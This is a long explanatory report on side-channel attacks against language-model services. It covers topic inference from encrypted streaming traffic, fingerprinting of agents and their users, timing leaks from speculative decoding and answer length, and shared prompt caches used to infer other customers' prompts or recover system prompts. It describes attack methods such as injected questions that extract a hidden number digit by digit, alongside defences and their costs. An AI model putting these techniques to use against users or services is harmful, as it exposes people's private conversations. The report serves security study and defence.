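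This conclusion calls for caution because McDonald and Bar Or did not publish a projection for padded traffic at 10,000 to one, which would test it directly. Comparing AUPRC scores across their experiments is also unreliable. LightGBM scored 91.3% on GPT-4o mini without padding in the main experiment, but 97.5% without padding and 92.9% with it in the later one. Padded traffic in the later experiment therefore scored higher than unpadded traffic in the main one. The later experiment may have used a different mix of target and unrelated conversations, which would change the score.

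McDonald and Bar Or also tested padding only against LightGBM, although DistilBERT had done slightly better on the same model in the main experiment. They work for the company whose defence they assessed. Their judgement may still be right, particularly for an attacker who sees only one conversation per person, but it doesn't cover an attacker who can watch the same people for months. It would be more convincing if an outside group had repeated the test.

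### How providers responded

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and waited until November to publish, to give companies time to act. They write that they contacted 28 providers, although the 28 models in their experiment came from only 11 services. They collected all their main results before any of the fixes.

OpenAI and xAI had fixed the problem by August 2025, and Mistral followed in September. Microsoft rated the risk as moderate and in October protected the models it hosts on Azure.

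Other providers declined to make changes, and several never answered. Neither the paper nor Microsoft's announcement names them. The news aggregator Particle News, in *Microsoft details Whisper Leak that reveals AI chat topics*, lists Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Google and DeepSeek as companies whose models had no fix, and attributes this to Microsoft's researchers. The list is hard to verify, and it seems to conflict with NetEcho, which reports that the Claude and Gemini chatbots already combined padding with batching in October 2025. Both could be true if the missing fixes concern the APIs that developers use, since a company can protect its own chatbot separately.

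Particle News also reports that the researchers knew of no attacks outside the laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because a provider cannot detect an observer who records traffic without changing it. An observer could also save encrypted traffic and analyse it later. Padding introduced in 2025 does not protect conversations recorded earlier, although the observer would still need examples of how the same service behaved at the time to train a classifier.

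By 2026, no one seems to have independently replicated Whisper Leak, and the providers that had declined to act seem to have made no announcement. Papers from that year, including *Detecting Shadow AI* and *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, cite the attack as evidence that encrypted traffic reveals topics, but investigate other questions. McDonald and Bar Or have published their code and data-collection tools, so another group could rerun the experiment with a larger set of unrelated questions and with padding switched on.

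Microsoft advises people worried about the attack to avoid highly sensitive topics on networks they don't trust, and to prefer providers that have added protection. It also recommends a virtual private network (VPN), which sends all of a user's traffic through an encrypted connection to another company. A VPN makes it harder for someone on the same Wi-Fi to pick out the chatbot's traffic, but the VPN company can see the record sizes and timing. Turning off streaming, where a service allows it, removes the sequence of sizes and gaps that Whisper Leak relies on, so an observer can see only the reply's total length and how long it took to arrive.

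## What the encrypted traffic of AI agents reveals

Turning off streaming hides much less for an AI agent than for a chatbot. A chatbot answers a question with one reply, but an agent may call its model many times during a task. Even if every reply arrives in one piece, an observer can see when each call happens and how much data it carries. Researchers have used this traffic to guess which model or agent someone is using and what kind of task it is doing, far more accurately than chance. They have also tried to infer the user's occupation and habits, but the evidence that this works is much weaker.

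### Why agents leave a richer trace

An agent works in a loop. It sends a request to the model, runs the tool specified in the reply and sends back the result, repeating these steps until the task is finished. Suppose someone wants a summary of recent research on a drug. The agent sends a request and gets a short reply specifying a search. It pauses while the search runs, then sends a much larger request containing the search results and receives a long summary. Requests tend to grow during a task because each one usually includes the results of earlier steps.

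Different tools also produce different traffic patterns. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) recorded the traffic of agents on ChatGPT. A web search produced one burst for the retrieval and another for the summary. Image generation produced some text, then a pause, then a large burst of data. A conversation without tools produced a fairly even stream.

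How much an observer sees depends on where the agent runs. If it runs on the user's computer, someone on the same network can see its connections to the model separately from its connections to other websites. The agents that Zhang, Deng and colleagues recorded ran their tools on OpenAI's servers, which hid the tools' connections. The pauses were still visible in the traffic to the user, and the browser sometimes loaded material from other companies' sites.

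### Recognising the model and the type of question

In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, released in September 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues test attacks on both ordinary chats and teams of agents. For the chats, they downloaded ten fairly small models and ran them on their own server. They used 60 prompts, split evenly among six categories: summaries, code, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanations and adversarial requests. They sent each prompt to each model 100 times, for a total of 60,000 interactions.

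The researchers calculated 168 statistics for each interaction from the size, direction and timing of its packets. In a closed-world test, they gave these statistics to a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees.

| What the classifier had to identify | Chance | Accuracy in the abstract | Accuracy in the detailed results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 10 models | 10% | 97.7% | 95.7% |
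| One of 6 prompt categories | 16.7% | 76.7% | 67.4% |
| One of 10 agent tasks | 10% | Up to 90.7% | 85.3% to 86.0% |

Pouryousef and colleagues do not explain why the figures in the abstract are higher than those in the detailed results. The detailed results are a better guide because they come with a description of the tests.

No prompt appeared in both the training and test data. For the prompt categories, the classifier trained on recordings of 48 prompts and was tested on recordings of the other 12. This is much better than splitting the 60,000 recordings at random, which would have let the classifier recognise individual prompts it had already seen. But each category still had only ten prompts, and recording the same logic puzzle 1,000 times doesn't show what the traffic from other logic puzzles looks like.

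The length of the user's request helped identify its category. The median request for a summary was 1,388 bytes, compared with 78 to 283 bytes for the other categories, presumably because it included the text to summarise. Requests alone were enough to identify the category 51.7% of the time. Pouryousef and colleagues therefore ran a harder test using only the replies, which produced the 67.4% in the table. The classifier recognised 80% of summaries but only 53% of code requests, which it often mistook for mathematics.

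The classifier identified the model mainly from bursts, which are runs of packets travelling in the same direction. Burst statistics alone gave 94.2% accuracy, while the overall volume and direction of the traffic gave only 30.2%. The size of the smallest burst in a reply was particularly revealing because it was almost constant for each model and took eight different values across the ten models. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that this may come from extra information that the server software adds to the reply.

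That extra information could include the model's name. Server software often puts the name in every streamed message, so a longer name makes a longer message. The ten names printed in the paper have eight different lengths. The two models the classifier confused most often, Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning and LLMTwin-Llama-3.1-8B, both have 20-character names. This comparison is not in the paper, and the match could be a coincidence, since the server may have used other names. If the names are responsible, an operator could remove much of the fingerprint by padding or deleting them. They can't be the only cause, because the classifier identified the model from timing alone 66.5% of the time.

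Adding extra instructions before and after each prompt reduced the attack's accuracy in identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature reduced it to between 75.0% and 88.8%. These changes would probably offer less protection against an attacker who trained on altered prompts and different temperatures. Accuracy was still 92.2% when the number of candidate models doubled to 20.

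Identifying the model could help an attacker carry out other attacks that depend on knowing it, such as NetEcho. But Pouryousef and colleagues did not test commercial services, where the provider may spread requests over many machines and the load changes throughout the day.

### Recognising what a team of agents is doing

For the second half of the benchmark, Pouryousef and colleagues recorded teams of two to five agents. The teams did 15 tasks of each of ten types, including bargaining, fixing software bugs, analysing contracts and answering medical questions. In some runs a central planner coordinated the team, and in others all the agents could communicate directly. Every agent used the same small Llama model, so differences between models could not reveal the task.

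The abstract reports 2,838 successful runs, but the methods section reports 4,070, of which 3,970 had valid traffic recordings. The paper doesn't explain the difference or make clear which set produced the 90.7% in the abstract.

In the detailed results, the classifier was 86.0% accurate for teams with a planner and 85.3% accurate for the others. As with the chats, it was tested on tasks it had not seen in training. However, six of the ten task types came from six different public collections, each probably with its own way of wording tasks. The classifier may have learned to recognise these formats as well as the work itself. At least half of the ten most useful statistics concerned data sent to the model, which would include the task's wording. The researchers excluded such data from the chat experiment because the length of the request made the category too easy to guess.

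A stricter test removed all statistics based on packet sizes or data volumes, leaving mainly the timing and order of the traffic. Accuracy fell to 58.7% with a planner and 54.0% without one, still more than five times the 10% expected by chance. This is better evidence that the way agents work reveals their task, and means padding packets would not fully hide that task.

An observer who saw only one agent's traffic could still identify the team's task 78.0% of the time when the team had a planner and 66.5% of the time when it did not. The attack is less accurate when the attacker doesn't know how the team is organised. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained the classifier on one kind of team and tested it on the other, its accuracy fell from 83% to 52%.

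These figures come from conditions that favoured the attacker. The researchers recorded the agents' traffic on a connection inside a single machine, so no internet delays disturbed the timing. They also assumed that the attacker could tell where each task began and ended, which would be harder if someone ran several agents at once.

### From the agent to its user

Zhang, Deng and colleagues studied whether an observer could tell which agent someone was using and what that revealed about the person. Their attack, AgentPrint, targets GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that people publish in OpenAI's store. They chose 50 popular GPTs, prepared 150 prompts for each and sent them with an automated browser. A neural network classified each conversation from the number of packets and bytes sent in each direction over time. The attack doesn't need the length of each token, so padding the tokens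 is unlikely to stop it.

AgentPrint identified the correct agent out of 50 with 86.7% accuracy, compared with 2% for guessing. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.866. Without the connections to other companies' sites, the F1 score fell to 0.824.

The choice of conversations made the agents easier to identify. Zhang, Deng and colleagues left out GPTs that used no tools and designed their prompts to trigger each agent's special functions. They also discarded text-only conversations of fewer than 500 characters. AgentPrint often confused agents that mainly produced plain text, so it would probably be less accurate in everyday use.

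The researchers also tested AgentPrint on traffic that included agents it was not trying to identify, and its F1 score fell slightly, to 0.848. But the test included only 428 recordings of these other agents, compared with 7,311 of the 50 targets, while OpenAI's store had more than 755,000 GPTs in October 2024. An observer searching for users of a rare medical agent would therefore face the same false-alarm problem as in Whisper Leak.

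Zhang, Deng and colleagues then tried to infer people's occupations from the agents they used. They scored how useful each agent would be for various kinds of work and combined the scores of a person's favourite agents to rank broad occupational groups, such as managers, medical workers and teachers. The correct group was among the top three for 73.9% of simulated users and 69.1% of real ones.

The result for real users is weaker than it looks. The researchers asked 49 people which of 55 agents they would be likely to use at work, then added random errors to imitate AgentPrint's mistakes, without recording these people's traffic. Thirty-three of the 49 were managers, technologists, or clerical and service workers, so always naming those three groups would have been right 67% of the time, almost as often as the attack. The attack's first choice was more informative, as it was correct 46% of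 the time, compared with 27% for always guessing "manager".

The simulated users are not strong evidence either. A language model generated a working day for each occupation and chose the agents that person might use. Another language model judged which agents were useful for which work. Both models may simply reflect the same assumptions about what a nurse or an engineer does.

An observer may not need to build up a profile, because using a particular agent can itself be revealing. Zhang, Deng and colleagues had a language model assess 12,432 GPTs. It classified 110 as directly revealing something specific about the user's health if used, and 25 as doing so for political orientation. These counts depend on the model's classifications, but someone who regularly consults an agent about cancer treatment might understandably not want their employer to know.

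For *PersonaFingerprint*, Song, Wang and Martin (2026) wrote 15 personality profiles, such as a price-sensitive shopper and an impatient skimmer, and told a language model to browse ten websites in the style of each. From 1,000 packets of encrypted traffic, a classifier identified the profile about 84% of the time. Random guessing among the 16 possible answers, which included "none of the 15", would be right about 6% of the time. Elsewhere, the paper gives 80% for what appears to be the same test.

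The experiment shows that an observer can distinguish between agents with different instructions, which could matter if someone's instructions to their agent reflect their own habits. No people took part in the browsing, so it doesn't show that real people fall into such recognisable types. When the agent followed a profile outside the 15, the classifier still assigned 34.4% of its traffic samples to one of them. Song and colleagues argue that even a wrong match could give an attacker a useful rough profile, but it could also lead to false conclusions about the person.

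These attacks have no well-tested defence. Zhang, Deng and colleagues suggest dummy packets, batching and reshaping the traffic, but call their analysis of these measures preliminary. Hiding an agent's pauses is especially awkward, because the service would have to either send fake traffic while a tool runs or delay the results.

### Finding unapproved agents

The same signals can help a company find agents that employees run without permission. *ANT* (2026) provides 276,417 recorded network flows, labelled with what the agents were doing, so researchers can test methods for spotting risky activity in encrypted traffic.

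Website owners may also want to recognise agents, for example to stop them copying protected content. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a test website that distinguished six web agents from one another, from people and from older automated crawlers with 100% accuracy. A website has an advantage over a network observer because it can read the requests it receives and record mouse movements and clicks. The researchers controlled the site and the agents' instructions, so accuracy on ordinary websites could be lower.

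*Detecting Shadow AI* argues that behaviour alone cannot reliably identify an agent on a company computer, because an ordinary program that contacts a remote server and runs commands may behave the same way. In a small test with artificial agents, two simple behavioural rules flagged every lookalike program. The paper's own detector, which checks whether a program is connected to a known AI service, flagged none. The rules used connections and running programs, not detailed traffic patterns, so a traffic classifier might do better.

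This kind of monitoring also raises a privacy problem, because traffic that reveals an unapproved agent may reveal what an employee is asking it. *Detecting Shadow AI* argues that inferring topics from traffic is too close to reading the content. Its detector does not examine content, and it shows employees a notice when it finds an agent. A company can often detect an unapproved agent from the installed software and the services it contacts, without inferring what the conversations are about.

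## Timing leaks from speculative decoding and answer length

An agent's traffic shows when each call to the model begins and ends, but the timing within a single reply can also leak information. Many services use speculative decoding, which makes a model generate predictable text faster than unusual text. A network observer can use this difference in speed to guess what the reply is about. The total time can also leak information, even when the service doesn't stream its replies.

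### Drafting and checking

In speculative decoding, the large model checks the small model's whole draft in one run, which takes little longer than writing a single token. It keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces the rejected token with its own. If it accepts the whole draft, it adds one more token. Every check therefore produces at least one token, and a drafted token can be kept only if the large model accepted all the tokens before it (Jones, Yuan and Maffeis, 2026, *Speedbumps*).

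Suppose the small model drafts four tokens at a time, so each check produces between one and five tokens. The table shows how the system might write two ten-token sentences, counting each word and the full stop as one token.

| Sentence | Tokens from each check | Number of checks |
|---|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | 5, 5 | 2 |
| The tall nun sold nine goats to a spy. | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 1 | 7 |

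The first sentence is a famous typing exercise, so all of the small model's drafts are correct. In the second, it correctly drafts only "The" and, later, "to a". If each check takes 50 milliseconds, the first sentence takes 100 milliseconds and the second takes 350. An observer sees two large bursts for the first sentence and seven small ones for the second.

If the large model accepts each drafted token with probability r, independently of the others, the average number of tokens per check is

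1 + r + r² + r³ + r⁴.

The second drafted token is accepted with probability r² because it counts only if the first is accepted too. The average is 4.1 tokens when r is 0.9 and 1.4 when r is 0.3.

Many services choose tokens partly at random. For these services, the large model accepts a drafted token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the large model's probability for that token and q is the small model's. This rule, together with a matching rule for replacing rejected tokens, ensures that the final text follows the large model's probabilities. Operators can therefore use speculative decoding without making the replies worse.

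In *Speculative Decoding*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the technique on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models. They found that the number of accepted tokens varied markedly between requests, datasets and positions within a reply.

### Which speed-ups leak

A speed-up leaks information through timing only if the time it saves depends on the text. Carlini and Nasr list three speed-ups that save time regardless of the text: quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely; FlashAttention, which reorganises how the hardware uses its memory; and distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one.

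Speculative decoding leaks information through timing, and so do related methods. Medusa adds parts to the large model that predict several tokens ahead, while lookahead decoding reuses phrases from earlier in the text. Mixture of depths skips some of the model's layers when a token needs less work. Carlini and Nasr successfully attacked five methods whose code is public, and inferred from the designs of three others, including mixture of depths, that they would leak too.

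### Telling conversations apart by timing

In Carlini and Nasr's simplest test, the user asked for either the first 50 numbers in order or 50 random numbers. The observer had already sent each request many times and fitted a statistical model to the delays. On open-source systems, the observer identified the user's request almost every time. The researchers limited every reply to 150 tokens, so the observer could not tell the requests apart by length.

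They then simulated users who wanted either medical advice or help with programming, and had ChatGPT write the users' follow-up messages. After eight follow-ups, the observer identified the topic between 89.5% and 99.8% of the time, depending on the speed-up. The paper's abstract summarises this as precision above 90%. The test used only two topics, so the figure doesn't apply to a search for rare medical questions in ordinary traffic.

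Commercial services were harder to attack, though they became more vulnerable as they became faster. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 answered easy and hard requests at the same speed. A January 2024 preview version was 10% faster on easy requests than on hard ones, and the April 2024 version was twice as fast on easy requests. The observer could tell the two number requests apart 94.7% of the time for GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable of the OpenAI models tested.

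For Claude 3 Opus, timing alone gave the right answer only 60% of the time. Anthropic's servers sometimes put several tokens in one packet, which hid when each token was ready. But each token had its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so the size of a packet revealed how many tokens it held. Once Carlini and Nasr used packet sizes to correct the timings, the attack was right every time.

The most realistic test used the ChatGPT website, where the observer combined timing with packet sizes. The observer's classifier distinguished medical questions from programming questions 79% of the time for GPT-4 and 82% for GPT-4o. It also identified a story's language from ten options nearly half the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Carlini and Nasr used only 40 questions in the topic test and asked each one 20 times. They do not mention keeping the test questions out of the training data, so the classifier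 may have learned to recognise particular questions as well as topics.

### Extracting a secret number

Carlini and Nasr also tested their malicious-company scenario, in which the attacker can add text to the victim's prompt and time the replies but not read them.

In one experiment, the victim's prompt was one of 1,000 known questions. The attacker added 100 different instructions to it, one at a time, and compared the delays with earlier recordings of every combination of question and instruction. The comparison identified the question correctly every time with all five speed-ups.

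In a harder test, Carlini and Nasr hid a number between 1 and 1,000 in the prompt. The attacker asked yes-or-no questions about its first digit, worded so that the small model always drafted "no" while the large model usually answered correctly. When the large model answered no, it accepted the draft, and the next token could follow at once. When it answered yes, it rejected the draft, and the next token had to wait for another round. The attacker could therefore use the delay before the second token to tell whether a guessed digit was right.

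The first wording worked only 56.2% of the time. Carlini and Nasr had GPT-4o rephrase it repeatedly and kept the best versions, which raised the success rate to 97.2% for about 20 cents. The attacker can repeat the process for the other digits, though some guesses will be wrong.

The paper's abstract gives phone numbers and credit card numbers as examples of what this attack can recover. Carlini and Nasr tested the attack only with invented numbers up to 1,000, on open-source models they ran themselves. They did not show it working on ChatGPT or Claude.

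### Counting accepted tokens

*When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) mainly uses packet sizes, which network congestion doesn't change. If a service sends all the tokens from one check together, a larger packet usually means the large model accepted more of the draft.

Wei and colleagues assumed that the victim would ask a medical chatbot one of 50 known questions, such as what causes shingles. They trained a classifier on up to 30 replies to each question and tested it on five new ones. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

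| Method | How it drafts tokens | Accuracy at temperature 0.3 | Accuracy at temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | Looks up matching text in a datastore | 100% | 99.6% |
| BiLD | Uses a small model | 95.2% | 63.6% |
| Lookahead decoding | Reuses earlier phrases | 91.6% | 61.2% |
| EAGLE | Uses the large model's internal features | 77.6% | 24.0% |

A higher temperature makes replies to the same question more varied and so harder to recognise. Rewording the questions had a larger effect. Accuracy fell to at most 40% for REST and about 20% for BiLD and lookahead decoding, so the attack depends heavily on the attacker knowing the exact question. In Whisper Leak, McDonald and Bar Or had more success with rewordings, but they trained their classifiers on many versions of one question.

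Packet sizes also depend on token lengths, which Weiss and colleagues exploited in their 2024 attack. To separate the two leaks, Wei and colleagues padded every token to the same length, leaving only the number of tokens visible. At temperature 0.3, accuracy fell to between 40% and 50% for lookahead decoding and to about 80% for BiLD. Padding individual tokens therefore doesn't stop the attack, but token lengths accounted for part of the accuracy in the table.

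The EAGLE results come from a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles from the user. On that server, Carlini and Nasr's timing method identified 14.4% of the questions, and 6.4% when Wei and colleagues simulated heavy load. The high accuracy that Carlini and Nasr reported is consistent with these results, because choosing between two questions is much easier than choosing among 50. The results show that packet sizes are a more reliable signal than timing when both are available.

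*Wiretapping LLMs* (Soleimani, Jia and colleagues, Yale University, 2025) also studies the bursts that speculative decoding produces. Zhang and colleagues report in NetEcho that the Yale classifiers identified about 70% of conversation topics. Wei and colleagues note that the attack exposed private details in medical and financial applications.

An ordinary user may be able to use speculative decoding to learn what data a service drafts its replies from. One such method, REST, copies its drafts from a datastore, which could contain company documents or other users' conversations. When several tokens arrive together, the user can tell that those words appear in the datastore. Wei and colleagues asked a model to write paragraphs containing common words, then to continue phrases they had already found. They collected about 35,000 different sequences in 20 minutes and 200,000 in three hours,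 at more than 25 tokens per second.

The datastore in this test held 120,000 public conversations, so Wei and colleagues did not expose any real secrets. Many of the sequences may also have been ordinary phrases. The large model accepts a drafted token only if it fits what it would write anyway, so unpredictable text, such as a password, would probably be hard to extract with this attack. Wei and colleagues recommend using only public data for drafting and removing personal details from it.

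### Making the drafts fail

An attacker can also reduce the speed-up from speculative decoding by causing the large model to reject more drafts. Jones and colleagues did this by adding a specially chosen string of tokens to a document that the victim's model would process. Across seven drafting methods, the string reduced the average speed-up by 12.2% to 36.8%, depending on the task. In the worst case, the large model ran 3.2 times as often for each token.

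This is a form of resource exhaustion because the victim pays for the additional computation. To find the string, the attacker needs access to the large model's internals and must know the victim's drafting method. The string also made the replies worse, and versions of it that preserved reply quality lost most of the slowdown.

### What the length of an answer reveals

An observer can time an answer even if the service sends it all at once. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, used this timing to infer the language of a translation and the result of a classification. On their own computers, the correlation between total time and number of tokens was at least 0.987, where 1 is perfect.

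Suppose a translation is 120 bytes long and the model takes 50 milliseconds per token. If the answer takes 1.5 seconds, it contains about 30 tokens, or 4 bytes per token. If it takes 3 seconds, it contains about 60 tokens, or 2 bytes per token. Models tend to split text into more tokens when its language is rare in their training data, so the number of bytes per token helps identify the language. The observer can also compare the lengths of the original and the translation, because the same sentence takes more bytes in some languages than in others.

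Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie tested this on three translation models running on a remote server. They used response times to identify the target language from nine to twelve options, with average precision of 83.2%, 75.8% and 81.3%. Precision was 100% for Chinese and Russian on all three models. Related languages were harder to tell apart, and precision for Spanish was only 51.8% on one model, Tower.

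These figures assume that the observer sees the same user translate 50 texts into the same language. For Tower, average precision fell from 82.5% to 48% when the observer saw only one translation, even though the observer knew the exact number of tokens in this test. An observer who compared only the lengths of the original and the translation, without using response time, still reached about 70% precision for Tower, so hiding the timing would leave much of the leak in place.

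The attack on classification applies to models that choose one of two labels and then explain the choice. If explanations for one label tend to be longer, an attacker can use the response time to guess which label the model chose. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie tested 12 tasks, including judging whether two arguments were similar. With neutral instructions and exact token counts, the attack on the open-source model Gemma 2 had average precision of 63.1% to 66.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

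Their higher figures come from instructions whose examples exaggerated the difference in length. An operator could write such examples by accident, but the researchers chose them to show how much the leak could grow. With these examples, the attack on GPT-4o reached 86.9% when the observer knew the exact token count and 74.7% when the observer relied on response times over the internet.

Timing was less accurate for GPT-4o because the correlation between time and token count was only 0.37. The time per token could more than double as conditions on OpenAI's servers changed. To compensate, the researchers sent their own requests every minute and used the delays to estimate the service's current speed. They suspect that speculative decoding may also have weakened the correlation. If so, it makes total answer length harder to measure, though it also creates a separate leak.

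### What the defences hide and what they cost

Turning off speculative decoding would stop its leak, but Carlini and Nasr say the technique can double a model's speed. They propose that the service instead release tokens at a constant rate by sending one message at each fixed interval. If no token is ready, it sends an empty message, and if several are ready, it holds back the extra ones.

Carlini and Nasr used the delays they measured for GPT-4o to estimate the overhead of sending messages at fixed intervals. Sending one every 10 milliseconds would add almost no delay but would use 50% to 300% more bandwidth. Sending one every 80 milliseconds would use less than 10% more bandwidth and delay each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds, but a 500-token reply would then take at least 40 seconds.

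Releasing tokens at a constant rate hides variation in the time between them, provided that every message is the same size, but it doesn't hide when the reply ends. If each token takes 80 milliseconds, an observer can estimate the length of the answer more accurately than if the rate varied.

Wei and colleagues tested batching and padding against their own attack at temperature 0.8.

| Defence | Lookahead decoding | BiLD | REST | Cost |
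|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 49.2% | 100% | None |
| Combining tokens from 20 checks | 9.2% | 11.2% | 52% | Text appears in jumps |
| Random padding of up to 48 bytes | 3.6% | 4.8% | 27.2% | 5 to 8 times as much token data |
| Padding the text in every packet to 1,024 bytes | 3.2% | 2% | 2% | 230 times as much token data |

Combining tokens adds no token data, but the delay between updates grows with the number of checks, and this defense gave the weakest protection for REST. Only padding every packet to the same size reduced all three attacks to about the level of guessing.

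The 230-fold increase overstates the overhead of fixed-size padding because it leaves out the data wrapped around the text. Padding the text in Cloudflare's 95-byte example packet to 1,024 bytes would make the packet about 12 times as large. Wei and colleagues chose 1,024 bytes to allow for up to 128 tokens per check, so a service with shorter drafts could use much less padding.

To hide the length of a whole answer, a translation service could delay every answer to match the language that needs the most tokens. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie estimate that this would increase response times by an average of 93% for Tower and about 13% for the other two models. The service would also have to pad the text, adding 67% for Tower and 108% for the others.

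For classification, asking the model for an explanation of exactly 60 words reduced the attack's precision from 88.2% to 61.9% for GPT-4o but did not help for Gemma 2, where precision rose from 79.3% to 80.3%. Leaving out the explanation would remove most of the variation in length, but explanations can improve the model's accuracy and help people check its decisions.

### Commercial services in 2025 and 2026

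Speculative decoding is common enough for these attacks to matter in practice. Wei and colleagues say that Google and Cerebras have adopted it. Jones and colleagues reported in October 2026 that widely used model-serving programs support it and that many operators turn it on to save money.

In *NetEcho*, the grouping of tokens helped identify topics for DeepSeek but not for GPT-4o. DeepSeek uses a related method called multi-token prediction, and when Zhang and colleagues sent it the same questions twice, the tokens arrived in almost the same groups. With OpenAI's GPT-4o API, 98% of packets contained exactly two tokens, which left almost no pattern to exploit. This conflicts with earlier results in *Wiretapping LLMs*. Zhang and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added other optimisations or deliberately rearranged its packets.

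They also ran their own vLLM servers with speculative decoding. The number of tokens in each group was enough to identify which of ten medical or legal topics was being discussed 61% to 78% of the time. Smaller companies that use this kind of software may be more exposed than the major chatbots that pad and batch their replies.

These measurements can go out of date quickly. When Carlini and Nasr repeated their attacks over a month in 2024, the attack on Claude remained effective, but the attack on GPT-3.5 suddenly became no better than guessing. They suspect OpenAI changed how it ran the model. A provider can introduce or remove this kind of leak whenever it updates its servers, and users would have no obvious way to notice.

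## Shared prompt caches: learning what other customers sent

When customers share a prompt cache, an unusually fast answer to a long prompt suggests that someone else recently sent the same opening text, so an attacker can learn about other customers' prompts without watching network traffic. In 2024, researchers at Stanford University found seven services that shared caches between unrelated customers. Recovering text that the attacker doesn't already know is much harder, and researchers have done it mainly on their own servers.

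### How a prompt cache works

Two prompts that begin with the same words have identical keys and values up to the first difference, because each token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two requests that begin "Help me translate this sentence into" and end with different languages. The server can reuse the keys and values for everything except the ending. It can't reuse any of them for a request that begins "Translate this sentence", because the first token is different.

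The serving program vLLM stores this work in blocks of 16 tokens. It labels each block with a hash, a short code computed from the block's tokens and all the tokens before them. When a new prompt arrives, the server looks up its blocks in order and reuses them until it reaches one that isn't stored. If the prompt shares its first 50 tokens with an earlier one, the server reuses three full blocks, or 48 tokens, and computes the rest. SGLang, another serving program, uses a tree that branches wherever two prompts differ, so it can match prompts one token at a time.

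Caches usually keep text for a short time. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Prompt caching*, the company's cache lasts five minutes by default, and each use restarts the five minutes. Customers have good reason to use it because cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal input price.

A hit shortens the time to first token because loading stored results is much faster than computing them. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimate that a fairly small model on a data-centre graphics processor takes 0.045 milliseconds to process a token and 0.00035 milliseconds to load one from the cache. For a 10,000-token document, the difference is easy to see:

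- computing: 10,000 × 0.045 = 450 milliseconds
- loading: 10,000 × 0.00035 = 3.5 milliseconds

An attacker can detect a delay of nearly half a second over the internet, but the 0.045 milliseconds saved on one token would be lost in ordinary network noise. Checking whether someone has sent a known document is therefore much easier than working out an unknown one word by word.

### The Stanford audit

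*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested which commercial services cached prompts and which customers shared the caches. The test prompts were strings of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else was likely to have sent.

The researchers produced cache hits by having a "victim" account send a prompt between 1 and 25 times, then having an "attacker" account send one that began with the same 4,750 letters. They produced cache misses by sending a new random string each time. They collected 250 response times of each kind and limited every reply to one token, so the response time was the time to first token.

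If a service has no cache, the two groups of times should look alike. Gu and colleagues compared them using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For any given time, such as half a second, the test compares the share of each group that was faster, and it measures the largest gap between the shares. They counted a service as caching prompts only if chance would produce such a large gap less than once in 100 million tests. They first used one account in both roles, then two accounts in the same organisation, and finally two unrelated accounts.

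"Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs" tested 17 providers in September and October 2024 and detected caching at eight. Seven shared a cache between unrelated customers: OpenAI, Microsoft Azure, Perplexity, Replicate, Fireworks AI, Deep Infra and Lepton AI. The eighth, Anthropic, shared its cache only within an organisation.

OpenAI is on this list because of the shared cache of text-embedding-3-small, an embedding model, which turns text into a vector for uses such as search. The OpenAI chat model in the audit, GPT-4o mini, shared its cache only within an organisation, consistent with OpenAI's documentation. The audit therefore doesn't show that strangers could test what others had sent to ChatGPT.

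The researchers could detect caching on most services after a single request from the victim. They needed 25 for the OpenAI and Azure embedding models, perhaps because each provider spread requests over several servers with separate caches. A document that a real victim sent only once would have been harder to detect on those models.

An attacker's success also depends on how clearly a single response time separates a cache hit from a miss. Average precision, the same measure as the AUPRC in Whisper Leak, was mostly around 0.8, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It stayed fairly high for prompts of more than about 1,000 tokens and fell towards 0.5 for very short ones.

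The audit could also miss a cache. DeepSeek reported cached tokens in its replies, but Gu and colleagues found no significant difference in its response times. They used the reported counts to confirm that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

Song and colleagues ran their own survey in August 2024 and listed Claude and DeepSeek among the services vulnerable to timing attacks. They describe sending the same requests repeatedly but don't mention using two accounts, so their results show that these services cached prompts, but not that unrelated customers shared the caches.

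Gu and colleagues told the providers about their findings in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper appeared.

Gu and colleagues also concluded from the audit that the OpenAI model was decoder-only, which OpenAI had not made public. In a decoder-only model, each token depends only on earlier tokens, so the server can reuse its results for the beginning of a prompt even when the ending changes. In an encoder, every token depends on all the others, so a new ending changes the results for the beginning too. The OpenAI model answered faster when only the beginning matched, and its output changed with the ending, so the server wasn't returning a stored answer. A customer can learn the architecture this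 way using a single account, so separating customers' caches doesn't prevent it.

### From a known text to an unknown one

In principle, an attacker who knows how a prompt begins can try different next words until one produces a cache hit, then do the same for the word after that. Gu and colleagues could not make this work on commercial services. They couldn't reliably detect one extra cached token, and a single mistake makes every later guess useless. Repeating a measurement doesn't help much, because the attacker's first test may put the guessed text in the cache and make the next test a hit.

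Song and colleagues overcame these problems on a local network. They targeted a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that the operator places before every conversation. The attacker could load these instructions into the cache at will by using the chatbot, and could also send requests directly to the same model server.

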